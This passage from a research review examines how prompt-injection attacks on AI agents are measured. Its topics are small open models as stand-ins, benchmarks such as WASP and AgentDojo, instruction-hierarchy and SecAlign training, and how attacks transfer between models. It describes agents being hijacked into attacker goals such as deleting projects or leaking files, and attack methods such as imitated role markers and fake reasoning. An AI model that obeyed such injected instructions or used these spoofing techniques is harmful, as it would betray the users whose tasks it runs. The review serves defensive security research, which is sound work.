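| Small model with better tools | 60% | 80% | 48% |

The first two success rates are almost the same, but the small model adopts the attacker's goal three times as often as the large one. It looks as safe as the large model only because it often fails to carry out the attack, and that protection disappears if the software around it improves, for example through clearer tool descriptions or retries of malformed calls. If such changes raise execution to 80%, attacks succeed 48% of the time, even though the model adopts the goal no more often than before. Better tools could add at most one point to the large model's rate, because it adopts the goal in only 20% of cases.

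### Web agents that started attacks but didn't finish them

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured the two steps separately for web-browsing agents. It used working copies of GitLab, a code-sharing site, and Reddit, a discussion forum. The attacker could do only what an ordinary user can, such as opening an issue or posting a comment. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project and changing the email address on an account. The user's own tasks were deliberately easy, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. Combining each goal with two user tasks and two versions of the attack gave 84 cases per agent.

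GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and decided whether the injection had diverted the agent from the user's task. A fixed rule then checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. The table shows some of the results from runs without a defensive prompt. The third column is the second divided by the first, on the assumption that every completed attack also counted as a diversion.

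| Agent and software | Diverted | Completed attacker's goal | Completed, of those diverted | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, VisualWebArena | 34.5% | 2.4% | 7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool calling | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, VisualWebArena | 32.1% | 1.2% | 4% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% | 56.0% |
| o1, tool calling | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% | 70.2% |

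GPT-4o-mini with tool calling was the safest agent in the table if only completed attacks count. But the injections diverted it more than half of the time, and it failed most of the user's very easy tasks. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, was diverted most often and finished the largest share of the attacks it started. Evtimov and colleagues call the general pattern "security by incompetence".

However, the second factor measures more than skill. Evtimov and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's runs by hand and found that it sometimes returned to the user's task after taking a first step towards the attacker's. More often, it clicked on irrelevant things while its reasoning still aimed at the attacker's goal. In one run, it opened the account settings as instructed, lost track of the reason, went looking for the user's issue, and finished neither task.

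The software caused some of this forgetting. VisualWebArena showed the model only the current page, its address and the user's request, so the model no longer had an instruction from one page when it reached the next. In one version of the attack, the goal appeared only in the page text, and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini ever completed it in this software. Agents whose software kept a history sometimes did, with o1 succeeding in 24% of cases. So a small change in tooling can matter as much in practice as in the worked example.

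An agent can also be diverted without adopting the attacker's goal, for example if it follows a link because the link seems necessary for the user's task. The other version of the attack gave the agent a link and mostly concealed the goal in the address. It diverted o1 in 98% of cases, but o1 completed only 10% of these attacks. Part of this gap may come from agents that never adopted the attacker's goal.

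These were early 2025 agents, and none was a small open model. Recent frontier agents seem much better at carrying out the injected goals they adopt. The highest completion rate in *WASP* was 17%, but in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tests newer models such as GPT-6-Sol on tasks with physical consequences, indirect injections succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases. An injection succeeds only if the agent both adopts the goal and executes it, so these agents must have executed at least 82% of the goals they adopted. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a stand-in that often fails to execute the goals it adopts could be very misleading about agents like these.

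### Telling inability from refusal

In the original AgentDojo tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this is because less capable models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection works. But a low success rate for a particular goal can mean either that the model didn't follow the injection or that it tried and failed. GPT-4o never completed an attack that told it to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker, though it often did one of the two. Attacks also rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing someone an authentication code. Sending that email takes much less work, so suspicion is a more likely explanation than inability.

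Small models can also resist an attack because they are suspicious of it. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested injections that wait for a trigger, using nine kinds of attacker goal and tools that really carried out the calls. The two most capable models acted on between seven and nine kinds of goal. The smaller open models, from the Qwen family, acted almost exclusively on one, which involved access to Slack, and did so at most 19% of the time. They refused the others, often pointing out that the text looked like phishing, so incompetence does not explain their low rates.

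Reading the logs of failed attacks is the most direct way to tell whether a model resisted an attack or was unable to carry it out. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent in the Middle*, did this for three commercial agents, asking each to exploit 44 known vulnerabilities in web applications. They first ran every attack with a script that called the application's tools directly, which showed that 40 were possible. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each completed all 40 at least once in five tries per request, and xAI's Grok Build completed 38. No agent lost a case by refusing. Grok Build lost its two because it made malformed calls or gave up partway. It made similar mistakes on legitimate work, completing 76% of those attempts compared with 82% for Claude Code.

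Execution failures therefore explain the whole difference between the agents, but that difference is only two cases, and Grok Build completed one of them when given a larger budget. The attacker was also a malicious user, not someone planting instructions in data, and the tests included no small models. The result is better evidence for the method than for any claim about which agents resist injection.

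### Agents that never see the injection

An agent can also look safe because it never reaches the attack. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile Probe*, point out that two phone agents given the same task may go through different screens. If the attacker's text is on only one of those routes, a benchmark records the agent that took the other route as safe without having tested it. To avoid this, they watch the agent's route first and then place the injection along it.

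In one of *WASP*'s user tasks, an agent could avoid the attack without ever reading it. The task was to post a fixed comment on an issue, which didn't require reading the description that contained the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces this task with one in which the right comment depends on the description.

Including this step gives a formula with three factors:

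P(success) = P(reaches) × P(adopts | reaches) × P(executes | adopts)

An attack on a weak model can fail at the first step as well as the last, for example if the model never manages to open the email that contains the attack. A low attack success rate is then even weaker evidence of whether the model would have obeyed.

### Corrections and their limits

To test whether a model can carry out an attack, a researcher can give it the attacker's task as an ordinary user request instead of injecting it. If the model fails, its resistance to that attack is weak evidence that it can withstand injections. AgentDojo makes this test fairly easy because its attacker goals have the same format as its user tasks and come with their own checks for success.

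The success rate on these requests is only a rough guide to how well the model carries out the attacker's task during an attack. A hijacked agent also has the user's task in front of it, and perhaps some half-finished work, so it may do worse. Suppose the small model in the worked example completes 50% of the attacker's tasks when given them alone, but only 30% once an injection has hijacked it. Dividing its 18% attack success rate by 50% would suggest that it adopts the attacker's goal in 36% of cases, when the true figure is 60%. The error can also go the other way, because a model might refuse to send all the user's money to a stranger when asked outright, but do it when an injection presents the transfer as a routine step.

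*WASP* scores diversion separately from completed attacks. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, also does this, using different evaluators for attempted and completed attacks. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a study of a defence on models derived from Llama, uses both of *WASP*'s scores. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any diversion as a successful attack, to be cautious. This is sensible for a defence meant to stop the agent from following injections at all, but it would overstate the damage an attacker could do.

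Diversion is harder to measure than completion because it requires interpreting the agent's behaviour. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) labelled each step of 12,536 synthetic agent runs to show where an injection enters and whether the agent resists it or starts serving the attacker. They found that a language model used to screen the data misclassified legitimate content that looked like an attack. If a judge misses some diversions, the researcher will overestimate how often the agent carries out the attacker's goals once it adopts them.

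Evtimov and colleagues left out o1's results on VisualWebArena because o1 didn't format its actions as the software required, and its failures would have looked like resistance to attacks. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) applies a similar rule to individual injections. It counts only those the agent reached and ignores any action matching the injection if the agent also took that action without an attack.

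Nobody knows what the model would have done in the excluded runs. In the tests on real web pages, for example, some models could not handle long inputs and gave no usable answer. A small model might follow the injection in 4% of runs and give no usable answer in another 16%. Its true rate would then be somewhere between 4%, if it would have followed none of the injections in the unusable runs, and 20%, if it would have followed all of them. For a larger model that follows 1% and gives no usable answer in another 4%, the range is 1% to 5%. The ranges overlap slightly, so the unusable answers could account for the whole difference between the two models, but only if the models would have behaved very differently in those runs.

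Unusable answers can also distort comparisons between page formats. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed fewer injections when a page kept its original structure, and they think the structure helped models recognise what they were reading. But these raw pages are also longer and harder for a small model to process. If more of its answers to them are unusable, some of the apparent benefit comes from failure to do the task.

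Excluding runs without valid answers also changes the mix of cases. A weak model gives valid answers mainly on easy cases, while a strong model gives them on nearly all cases, so their rates are measured on different sets. Comparing the models only on cases that both could handle fixes this, but it leaves out the hard cases, which may be the ones an attacker cares about.

If two models complete the same share of legitimate tasks, a difference in how often attacks on them succeed is less likely to come from skill. Many benchmarks don't allow this comparison because they measure only safety. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found this in 24 of the 40 benchmarks they reviewed. They also note that 26 gave agents a restricted set of tools, which makes it hard to tell a safe agent from one that lacks the means to do harm.

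Even when utility figures exist, they may come from tasks that are too easy to show differences in ability. In *WASP*, GPT-4o-mini in VisualWebArena and o1 with tool calling completed 75% and 70% of the user's tasks under attack. On a harder set of tasks without injections, they scored 11% and 21%. o1 also completed seven times as many attacks as GPT-4o-mini. Scores on the harder tasks can also mislead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed only 2% of them, compared with 19% for GPT-4o, yet it completed five attacks and GPT-4o completed one. The agents used different software, so a score on one kind of task didn't predict performance on another.

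Researchers may also be unable to find a small model with the same utility as a frontier agent. For example, Gemma 3 4B had low utility in Hofer and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. Comparing the two models only on tasks that both can complete would be fairer, but it would exclude most of the work people want a frontier agent to do.

### Which way the error runs

A model's inability to carry out an attack can only lower the attack success rate. If a small model and the frontier model it stands in for are equally willing to adopt the attacker's goal, the small model's lack of skill makes the setting look safer than it is. But small models may also be more willing, which raises the rate. In the worked example, the small model's 18% is close to the large model's 19% only because these two effects almost cancel. The small model's rate would not be a reliable estimate if either model's tools or training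 changed.

An unskilled stand-in can also hide the benefit of a defence. If a defence reduces adoption without affecting execution, the fall in attack success is

fall in P(success) = fall in P(adopts) × P(executes | adopts)

Suppose a defence halves how often the small model adopts the attacker's goal, from 60% to 30%. Attack success then falls from 18% to 9% with the model's original tools, and from 48% to 24% with better ones. Both rates halve, but the smaller fall is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, a researcher would need about 220 independent cases per condition with the original tools and about 60 with the better ones. If the model could execute only 5% of the goals it adopted, the researcher would need about 1,500.

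In *WASP*, a warning in GPT-4o's system prompt reduced diversions from 36 to 19 out of 84 when the model worked from annotated screenshots, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. Completed attacks fell from three to one, which could easily be chance. A researcher who recorded only completed attacks would have had almost no evidence that the warning worked.

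## How does training in instruction following change susceptibility?

Training a model to follow instructions can, on its own, make it easier to hijack. Resistance comes largely from further training that teaches the model to follow only instructions from sources entitled to give them. Small open models often seem to have had less of this training than frontier agents, and that difference may matter more than size when researchers use them as stand-ins.

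### Two skills

Suppose a user asks an assistant to translate a letter, and the letter contains a request to send a copy to someone else. A model that follows instructions well can do both, but whether it should send the copy depends on who is asking. A model can be excellent at carrying out instructions and still take almost no account of who gave them.

Tests can easily confuse these skills. If the developer asks for exactly 300 words, the user demands 500 and the model writes 430, it may have given in to the user or simply miscounted. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, avoid this problem by using tasks that are easy when nothing interferes. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, correct for it with a ratio:

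conflict resistance = performance with a conflicting instruction / performance without one

A model that completes 90% of tasks normally and 45% when a lower-ranking message interferes scores 50%, the ratio of the second figure to the first. A weaker model that completes 50% normally and 45% under interference scores 90%. The two do equally well under interference, but the weaker one is much better at following the right source.

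### Why role markers depend on training

The role markers that a template puts between the parts of a conversation began as a formatting trick. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that a model trained only to continue text might respond to an arithmetic problem with another problem instead of the answer. Users therefore started labelling the turns in plain text, and developers later replaced these labels with special tokens that software inserts. Developers now also rely on the tokens for security, for example to show that the user's instructions take priority over text from a web page.

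The tokens affect a model's behaviour only to the extent that it has learned in training to respond to them differently. Some of this learning is accidental. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary training conversations teach a model to defer to the system message, because the assistant in them almost always obeys it. But when all the sources in a conversation agree, the model gets no practice in choosing between them, which it has to do when it reads an injection.

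### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking, using two kinds of example.

In the first kind, the lower-ranking instruction fits with the higher one, so the model should follow it. They took a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into pieces, put the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once.

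In the second kind, the lower-ranking instruction doesn't fit the higher-ranking one, and the model should respond as if the lower-ranking instruction weren't there. In one example, the developer asks for the main verbs in a text that contains an order to issue a greeting. The correct response lists the verbs, including those in the order. For web browsing, the researchers trained another model to write injections, rewarding it whenever it confused the original model, and used the resulting injections as training examples.

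Wallace and colleagues found that training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy improved its robustness in all of their main tests, by up to 63%. Robustness also improved by up to 34% against kinds of attack they had deliberately left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the hierarchy in the system message worked far less well, so a researcher can't expect a prompt alone to make an untrained model a good stand-in. The trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still get through.

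Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, state the hierarchy as a rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the i-th source, counting down from the highest rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Each source can narrow the choice that higher sources have left open, but it can't overrule them.

Taken literally, this rule would let many injections through. If the user wants a summary of an email and the email asks the agent to forward it to a stranger, the agent can do both without conflict. Wallace and colleagues had avoided this problem by training the model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing or using tools. This means ignoring harmless instructions too, and they describe the approach as a simplification to refine later.

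In *IH-Challenge*, a short program determines the reward by checking whether the response satisfies the higher-ranking instruction, for example by searching the response for a secret PIN. During training, an attacker model writes the lower-ranking message and tests drafts on the current version of the model being trained, so the attacks get harder as that model improves. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. Leaving these tasks out raised average robustness from 94.1% to 95.7% but cut the score on harmless requests from 95.0% to 83.1%.

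After the training, GPT-5-Mini resisted all injections in an internal OpenAI test, up from 44%. Human attackers, who could keep revising their attempts, still sometimes succeeded. On tasks like those used in training, they beat the original model in 36.2% of cases and the trained one in 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained model (52 compared with 33). The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary chat.

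Other researchers have varied the penalties and the training examples. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks of instruction and factors the severity of a violation into training. Chen and colleagues wrote 9,544 examples in which the system message and the user's message each ask the model to transform the other. The system message might ask the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user's message asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response puts the user's message inside tags without obeying it.

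These odd examples raised average conflict resistance by 34.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points in Gemma 4 12B, on four benchmarks that include injections in tool outputs. Average performance on tasks without a conflict changed by less than two points. Chen and colleagues didn't test attacks developed against the trained models, so the gains may not hold against a determined attacker. The results do show that recent small open models had much room to improve at choosing whose instructions to follow, and that their size didn't prevent the improvement.

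### SecAlign and the open hardened models

SecAlign trains a model to respect one boundary, between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The developer's software must put the data in a separate part of the template. In one training example, the instruction asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data reads "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred response is an omelette recipe, and the rejected one is about yoga.

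The model learns from such pairs by direct preference optimisation, which minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here x is the input, y₊ the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. The model being trained assigns probability π to a response, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns it π₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the trained model stays to the original. The two models are identical at the start, so L is log 2. L falls as the trained model shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one.

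The original version of SecAlign always put injections at the end of the data, so Llama 3.3 70B partly learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, even when it was the user's. The share of AgentDojo user tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. *Meta-SecAlign* moved about half of the injections to the beginning and used the unmodified model's own answers as training targets. This raised the share to 84.5%, above the unmodified model's, apparently because the model stopped getting stuck in loops or failing to call tools.

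The table shows attack success rates before and after this training. In the text tasks, the model only had to produce an answer, without using tools.

| Model | Text tasks, before | Text tasks, after | AgentDojo, before | AgentDojo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 100% | 0% | 26.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.7% | 0.5% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout (109B) | 87.0% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 1.2% |

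On the text tasks, training mattered much more than size. The trained 4B model was far more resistant than an untrained model with 27 times as many parameters. The AgentDojo rates before training are harder to interpret, because the 4B model completed only 43% of the user's tasks and may often have been unable to carry out the attacker's.

All of these attacks were static. On the text tasks, an adaptive attack that used the model's gradients succeeded in 20.7% of cases against the hardened Llama 3.1 8B, down from 87.0% before hardening, and in 47.1% against the hardened Llama 3.3 70B, down from 98.1%. Meta has released both hardened models, so anyone can run this kind of test.

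Human attackers also succeeded against the 70B SecAlign model, the hardened Llama model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. It was more vulnerable there than any Claude or GPT-5 model. For their reruns, Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks per model in each scenario, which gave them 217 for SecAlign and 44 for Claude Opus 4.5. Because of that cap, SecAlign's 217 must come from at least 25 of the 33 scenarios that didn't require reading screenshots. The Arena didn't include the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, so its results can't be used to measure how much the training helped.

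The models' ranking depends on the test. SEP adds a stray request to a text that a model is processing. The hardened 70B model followed 4.0% of these requests, compared with 52.6% for GPT-5 and 74.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. On AgentDojo, attacks on the three models succeeded 1.9%, 0.2% and 2.3% of the time, respectively. The commercial models may follow more of SEP's requests because those requests are harmless and their developers concentrated on training them to resist harmful injections. SecAlign instead trains a model to ignore any instruction in the data. An open model hardened this way therefore has a somewhat different kind of resistance to injection from the one a researcher wants to study in a frontier agent.

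### Imitated role markers

Once a model has learned to obey text between certain markers, an attacker can try to imitate those markers. *Meta-SecAlign* assumes that well-written software stops outside text from producing genuine markers, but the attacker can still write imitations.

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested this weakness on six large open models. On average, imitating a model's own markers raised the attack success rate from 5.2% to 32.1% on three of AgentDojo's environments, and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent, another benchmark of injections in tool outputs. The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, the rate rose from zero to 57% for GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, but by only about one point for xAI's Grok-2. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's markers are too slight to give injected text much authority.

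The weakness is partly specific to each model family. GLM-4.5 followed well under 1% of the InjecAgent injections that imitated other families' markers. A researcher who tests imitated markers on a stand-in from a different family from the target could easily conclude that the target is safe.

They also tested three closed models. These models' markers are secret, so the attacks imitated the markers of seven open model families. The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo.

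| Closed model | Plain injection | Average over seven sets of markers | Markers from the same company's open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | 17.7% | 40.1% |
| Grok-3 | 8.2% | 24.6% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.2% | 5.0% | 10.3% |

For GPT-4o and Grok-3, markers from the same company's open model were the most effective of the seven, which suggests that each company's open and closed models use similar templates. Gemini's rise of two points on 389 cases could easily be chance. Chang and colleagues tested no small open models, so these results don't show whether such models share the weakness.

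Text can imitate a role without using its markers. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical neutral text in different role markers and trained a classifier to recognise the role from a model's internal states. They then applied it to real user messages marked as tool output. In four open models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, the classifier still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool. The models seemed to identify the speaker more by how the text sounded than by its label.

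The classifier's rating of how closely an injected command resembled user text also predicted which attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the rating was lowest and 70% when it was highest. Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models resist injection mainly by recognising attacks like those seen in training, rather than by tracking where text came from. If so, a trained model may do very well on familiar attacks and badly on new ones.

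### Does reasoning first help?

There is little evidence that reasoning before acting makes a model less susceptible, although it gives the model a chance to notice that an instruction came from a source it shouldn't obey. Longer reasoning made little difference in the 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the Arena, had reasoning switched on.

The closest comparison on an open model uses Kimi K2. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,449 attacks that had succeeded on at least one model, 30% worked on the reasoning version and 35% on the non-reasoning version. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 8 points. The true benefit of reasoning could be larger, because the collection included 211 attacks that people had developed against the reasoning version and none against the other. But Moonshot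 released the two versions as separate models, so other differences in training could also explain the gap.

Kimi K2's result resembles the slight gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the 2025 challenge, but not the result for o3-mini, which hardly benefited. Kimi K2 is also far too large to be good evidence about whether reasoning would protect an 8-billion-parameter model.

Reasoning can also create a new weakness, because an attacker can imitate it. Ye and colleagues added text in the style of a model's own reasoning to requests for harmful content, and the model often accepted the conclusion even when the argument was absurd. When they kept the argument but rewrote it in a different style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Chang and colleagues added imitated reasoning markers to their attacks on three open models, and success rose in five of six comparisons. A model doesn't need to be reasoning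 for this to work. Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 attack strategies in the Arena, where most models ran with reasoning off. Fake reasoning had the highest success rate, although its lead over the next few was small.

Stand-ins also often differ from their targets in whether they reason. *Meta-SecAlign* trained Qwen3.6 27B with its reasoning switched off, and Chen and colleagues did the same with their two small models. A researcher who uses one of these models in place of a frontier agent that reasons will not learn whether the reasoning makes the agent less susceptible.

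### Choosing a stand-in without the training

Researchers can't learn how an attack gets past hierarchy training by testing a model without that training, because its high attack success rate mostly reflects the missing training. Using a larger model that also lacks the training doesn't solve this, since Llama 3.3 70B still had an attack success rate of 95.7% on the text tasks. A small model with the training is more informative, and the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign and the published *IH-Challenge* tasks make one fairly easy to obtain.

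Ordinary small models may still be useful stand-ins because some weaknesses seem to be common to models trained in very different ways. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the Arena's 41 scenarios and on nine models from several families. They suspect the cause is something the models share, such as training in instruction following. However, one participant wrote all 63 attacks, and the researchers found the group by searching through attacks that had already succeeded. The finding shows that a common weakness exists, but not how often an attack on one model would expose a weakness in another.

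Results from Ye and colleagues suggest that whether a stand-in is misleading may depend on how familiar the attack is. They made 100 attempts of each kind to get an agent to leak a file. Ordinary injections succeeded in 26% of attempts on the open model gpt-oss-20b, and in at most 2% on the larger gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. With imitated reasoning added, the rates for all six models were between 56% and 70%. Results from gpt-oss-20b alone would therefore have greatly overstated the danger that ordinary injections posed to the other models, which had probably learned to resist them, but would have been a good guide to the danger from imitated reasoning, which the others had not learned to resist. However, all six models come from OpenAI, and their rates were not similar for requests for harmful content. Imitated reasoning succeeded on those requests more than 80% of the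 time with o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, but between 17% and 52% of the time with the GPT-5 models.

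## Do attacks found on small models work on frontier agents?

Attacks found on small open models usually fail on the frontier agents that are hardest to hijack, though some work well on other commercial models. Attacks that succeed against a robust model are much more likely to work on other models. If an agent resists attacks developed on other models, that is poor evidence that it is safe, because attacks developed directly against it may still work.

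### Attacks developed on Qwen3 4B

Hofer and colleagues tested whether injections found on a small open model also work on frontier agents. They paired five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four environments, for a total of 80 task pairs, and compared two automated ways of finding injections. One uses gradients, and the other uses a second language model to write injections and revise them according to how the target responds. Each method produced single-task attacks, aimed at one task pair, and universal attacks, meant to work on many.

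The researchers ran each method four times and tried every resulting injection six times. On Qwen3 4B, search-based attacks succeeded in about 45% of runs and gradient-based ones in about 24%. They then replayed gradient-based attacks from Qwen3 4B, unchanged, on seven other models.

| Model | Single-task attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
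| Qwen3 235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attacks were less successful on the larger Qwen models but still worked, even on one with nearly 60 times as many parameters as the source model. They almost always failed on models outside the Qwen family, though Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception. Universal attacks transferred better than single-task ones. They kept three-quarters of their original success rate on Qwen3 32B, while single-task attacks kept two-fifths.

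The source rates in the table are much higher than 24% because Hofer and colleagues tried only attacks that had already worked at least once on Qwen3 4B, from 20 of the 80 task pairs. This makes sense for testing whether a working attack transfers, but an attack picked at random from everything the method produced would succeed less often on every model.

The selection may also make the drop in success rate from source to target look larger than it was. An attack with a true success rate of 10% has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in six tries. Among such attacks that do succeed at least once, the average success rate over the six tries is 21%, about twice the true rate. If the source rates come from the same runs used to choose the attacks, part of the apparent drop would appear even if the attacks were rerun on the source model. This effect can't explain why the attacks worked on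 about a quarter of tries on the large Qwen models and hardly ever on GPT-5.

The study's abstract says that attacks optimised on smaller open models do not transfer to frontier models like GPT-5. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the researchers replayed only gradient-based attacks. These surround the attacker's request with strings of odd tokens, whereas search-based attacks are readable text. The researchers did not test whether the search-based attacks, which were more successful on Qwen3 4B, would also fail on GPT-5. The study also used a single source model, and attacks developed on several models at once might transfer better.

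Gradients may not have helped much even on the source model. In two of the environments, a version of the method that chose its changes at random succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the version that used gradients. This matters because access to gradients is a major reason for developing attacks on open models.

### Attacks that transfer better

Gradient-based attacks can transfer badly even between small models. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), their success rate fell from 58.6% to 5.6% when the target changed to Llama 3.1, while the rate for attacks found by another method fell from 71.6% to 44.4%. The poor results on GPT-5 may therefore be due as much to the type of attack as to the target.

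*SEAL* (2026) found that some attacks developed on small Qwen and Llama models still worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. These attacks tamper with the tools an agent uses, unlike injections in an email or a web page. One of the two types tested transferred well to a broad range of models, and the other transferred less well.

Whether an attack transfers also depends on the target, and commercial models differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. *Heads of Security* (2026), which mainly proposes a defence, trained language models to write injections against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and two hardened versions of it. Each trained attacker wrote 100 injections, which the researchers tested on other models at low and medium reasoning settings where available.

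None of the injections worked on GPT-5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, and at most 4% worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. But between 59% and 91% worked on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 28% to 45% worked at the low setting and none worked at the medium setting, so a researcher could have reached opposite conclusions about the model by changing that setting. An attack counted as successful if the agent's first tool call named the attacker's tool, which is an easier test than AgentDojo's.

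Hofer and colleagues concluded that transfer depends mainly on model family. The Gemini results show that attacks can also transfer easily between families when the target is weak enough. The effects of family and robustness are hard to separate in the Qwen experiment, because every Qwen model was fairly easy to hijack and most of the models from other families were not.

### Transfer between models in the Arena

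The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena competition provides broader evidence because people attacked all 13 of its models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and recorded how often attacks that had succeeded on each source model worked on each target model.

| Source of the attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% when rerun | 44% to 81% |
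| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | 12% or more, up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Many attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had originally worked on, so a transfer rate of 44% is better than it looks. The natural comparison is the success rate of those reruns rather than 100%.

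Only 44 attacks in the collection came from Opus, so its lowest transfer rate has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, even if the attacks are independent. They may not be, because a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes. Participants could also adapt a strategy that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated transfer rates.

The 0% success rate for Qwen's attacks on Opus is more reliable. The organisers later published 95 of these attacks, and if 95 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 3%. Qwen3 VL 235B is far larger than a small open model, but it was still not a good source of attacks on Opus.

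Transfer also varied widely in an earlier competition run by the same company, Gray Swan. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, put the share of attacks that worked on other models at 15% to 50%.

### The arithmetic of asymmetry

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry. The benchmark combines 18 tasks on copies of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn with 35 injections based on persuasion techniques, for a total of 630 cases. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks the attacker's button or link. Across the six models tested, none of them small, attack success rates ranged from 13% on GPT-5 to 43% on DeepSeek-R1.

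Attack cases that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on the other models 82.5% of the time, on average. For cases that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, the average was 39.1%. Every model faced the same 630 cases, 80 of which succeeded on GPT-5, so the published percentages can be used to calculate how many of those 80 also succeeded on each of the other models.

| Model | Successes | Shared with GPT-5 | Share of GPT-5's successes | Share of the model's own successes |
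|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 59 | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 128 | 72 | 90.0% | 56.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 171 | 65 | 81.2% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 63 | 78.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 71 | 88.8% | 26.0% |

The last two columns divide the same number of shared cases by different totals. For DeepSeek-R1, 71 shared cases are 88.8% of GPT-5's 80 successes but only 26.0% of DeepSeek's 273. In general, for any fixed set of cases,

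P(works on robust | works on weak) = P(works on weak | works on robust) × P(works on robust) / P(works on weak)

When one model is much easier to hijack than the other, the transfer rates in the two directions have to differ. Only 80 attacks worked on GPT-5, compared with 273 on DeepSeek-R1, so the transfer rate from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 could not have exceeded 80/273, or 29.3%. The actual rate of 26.0% is low but close to that maximum.

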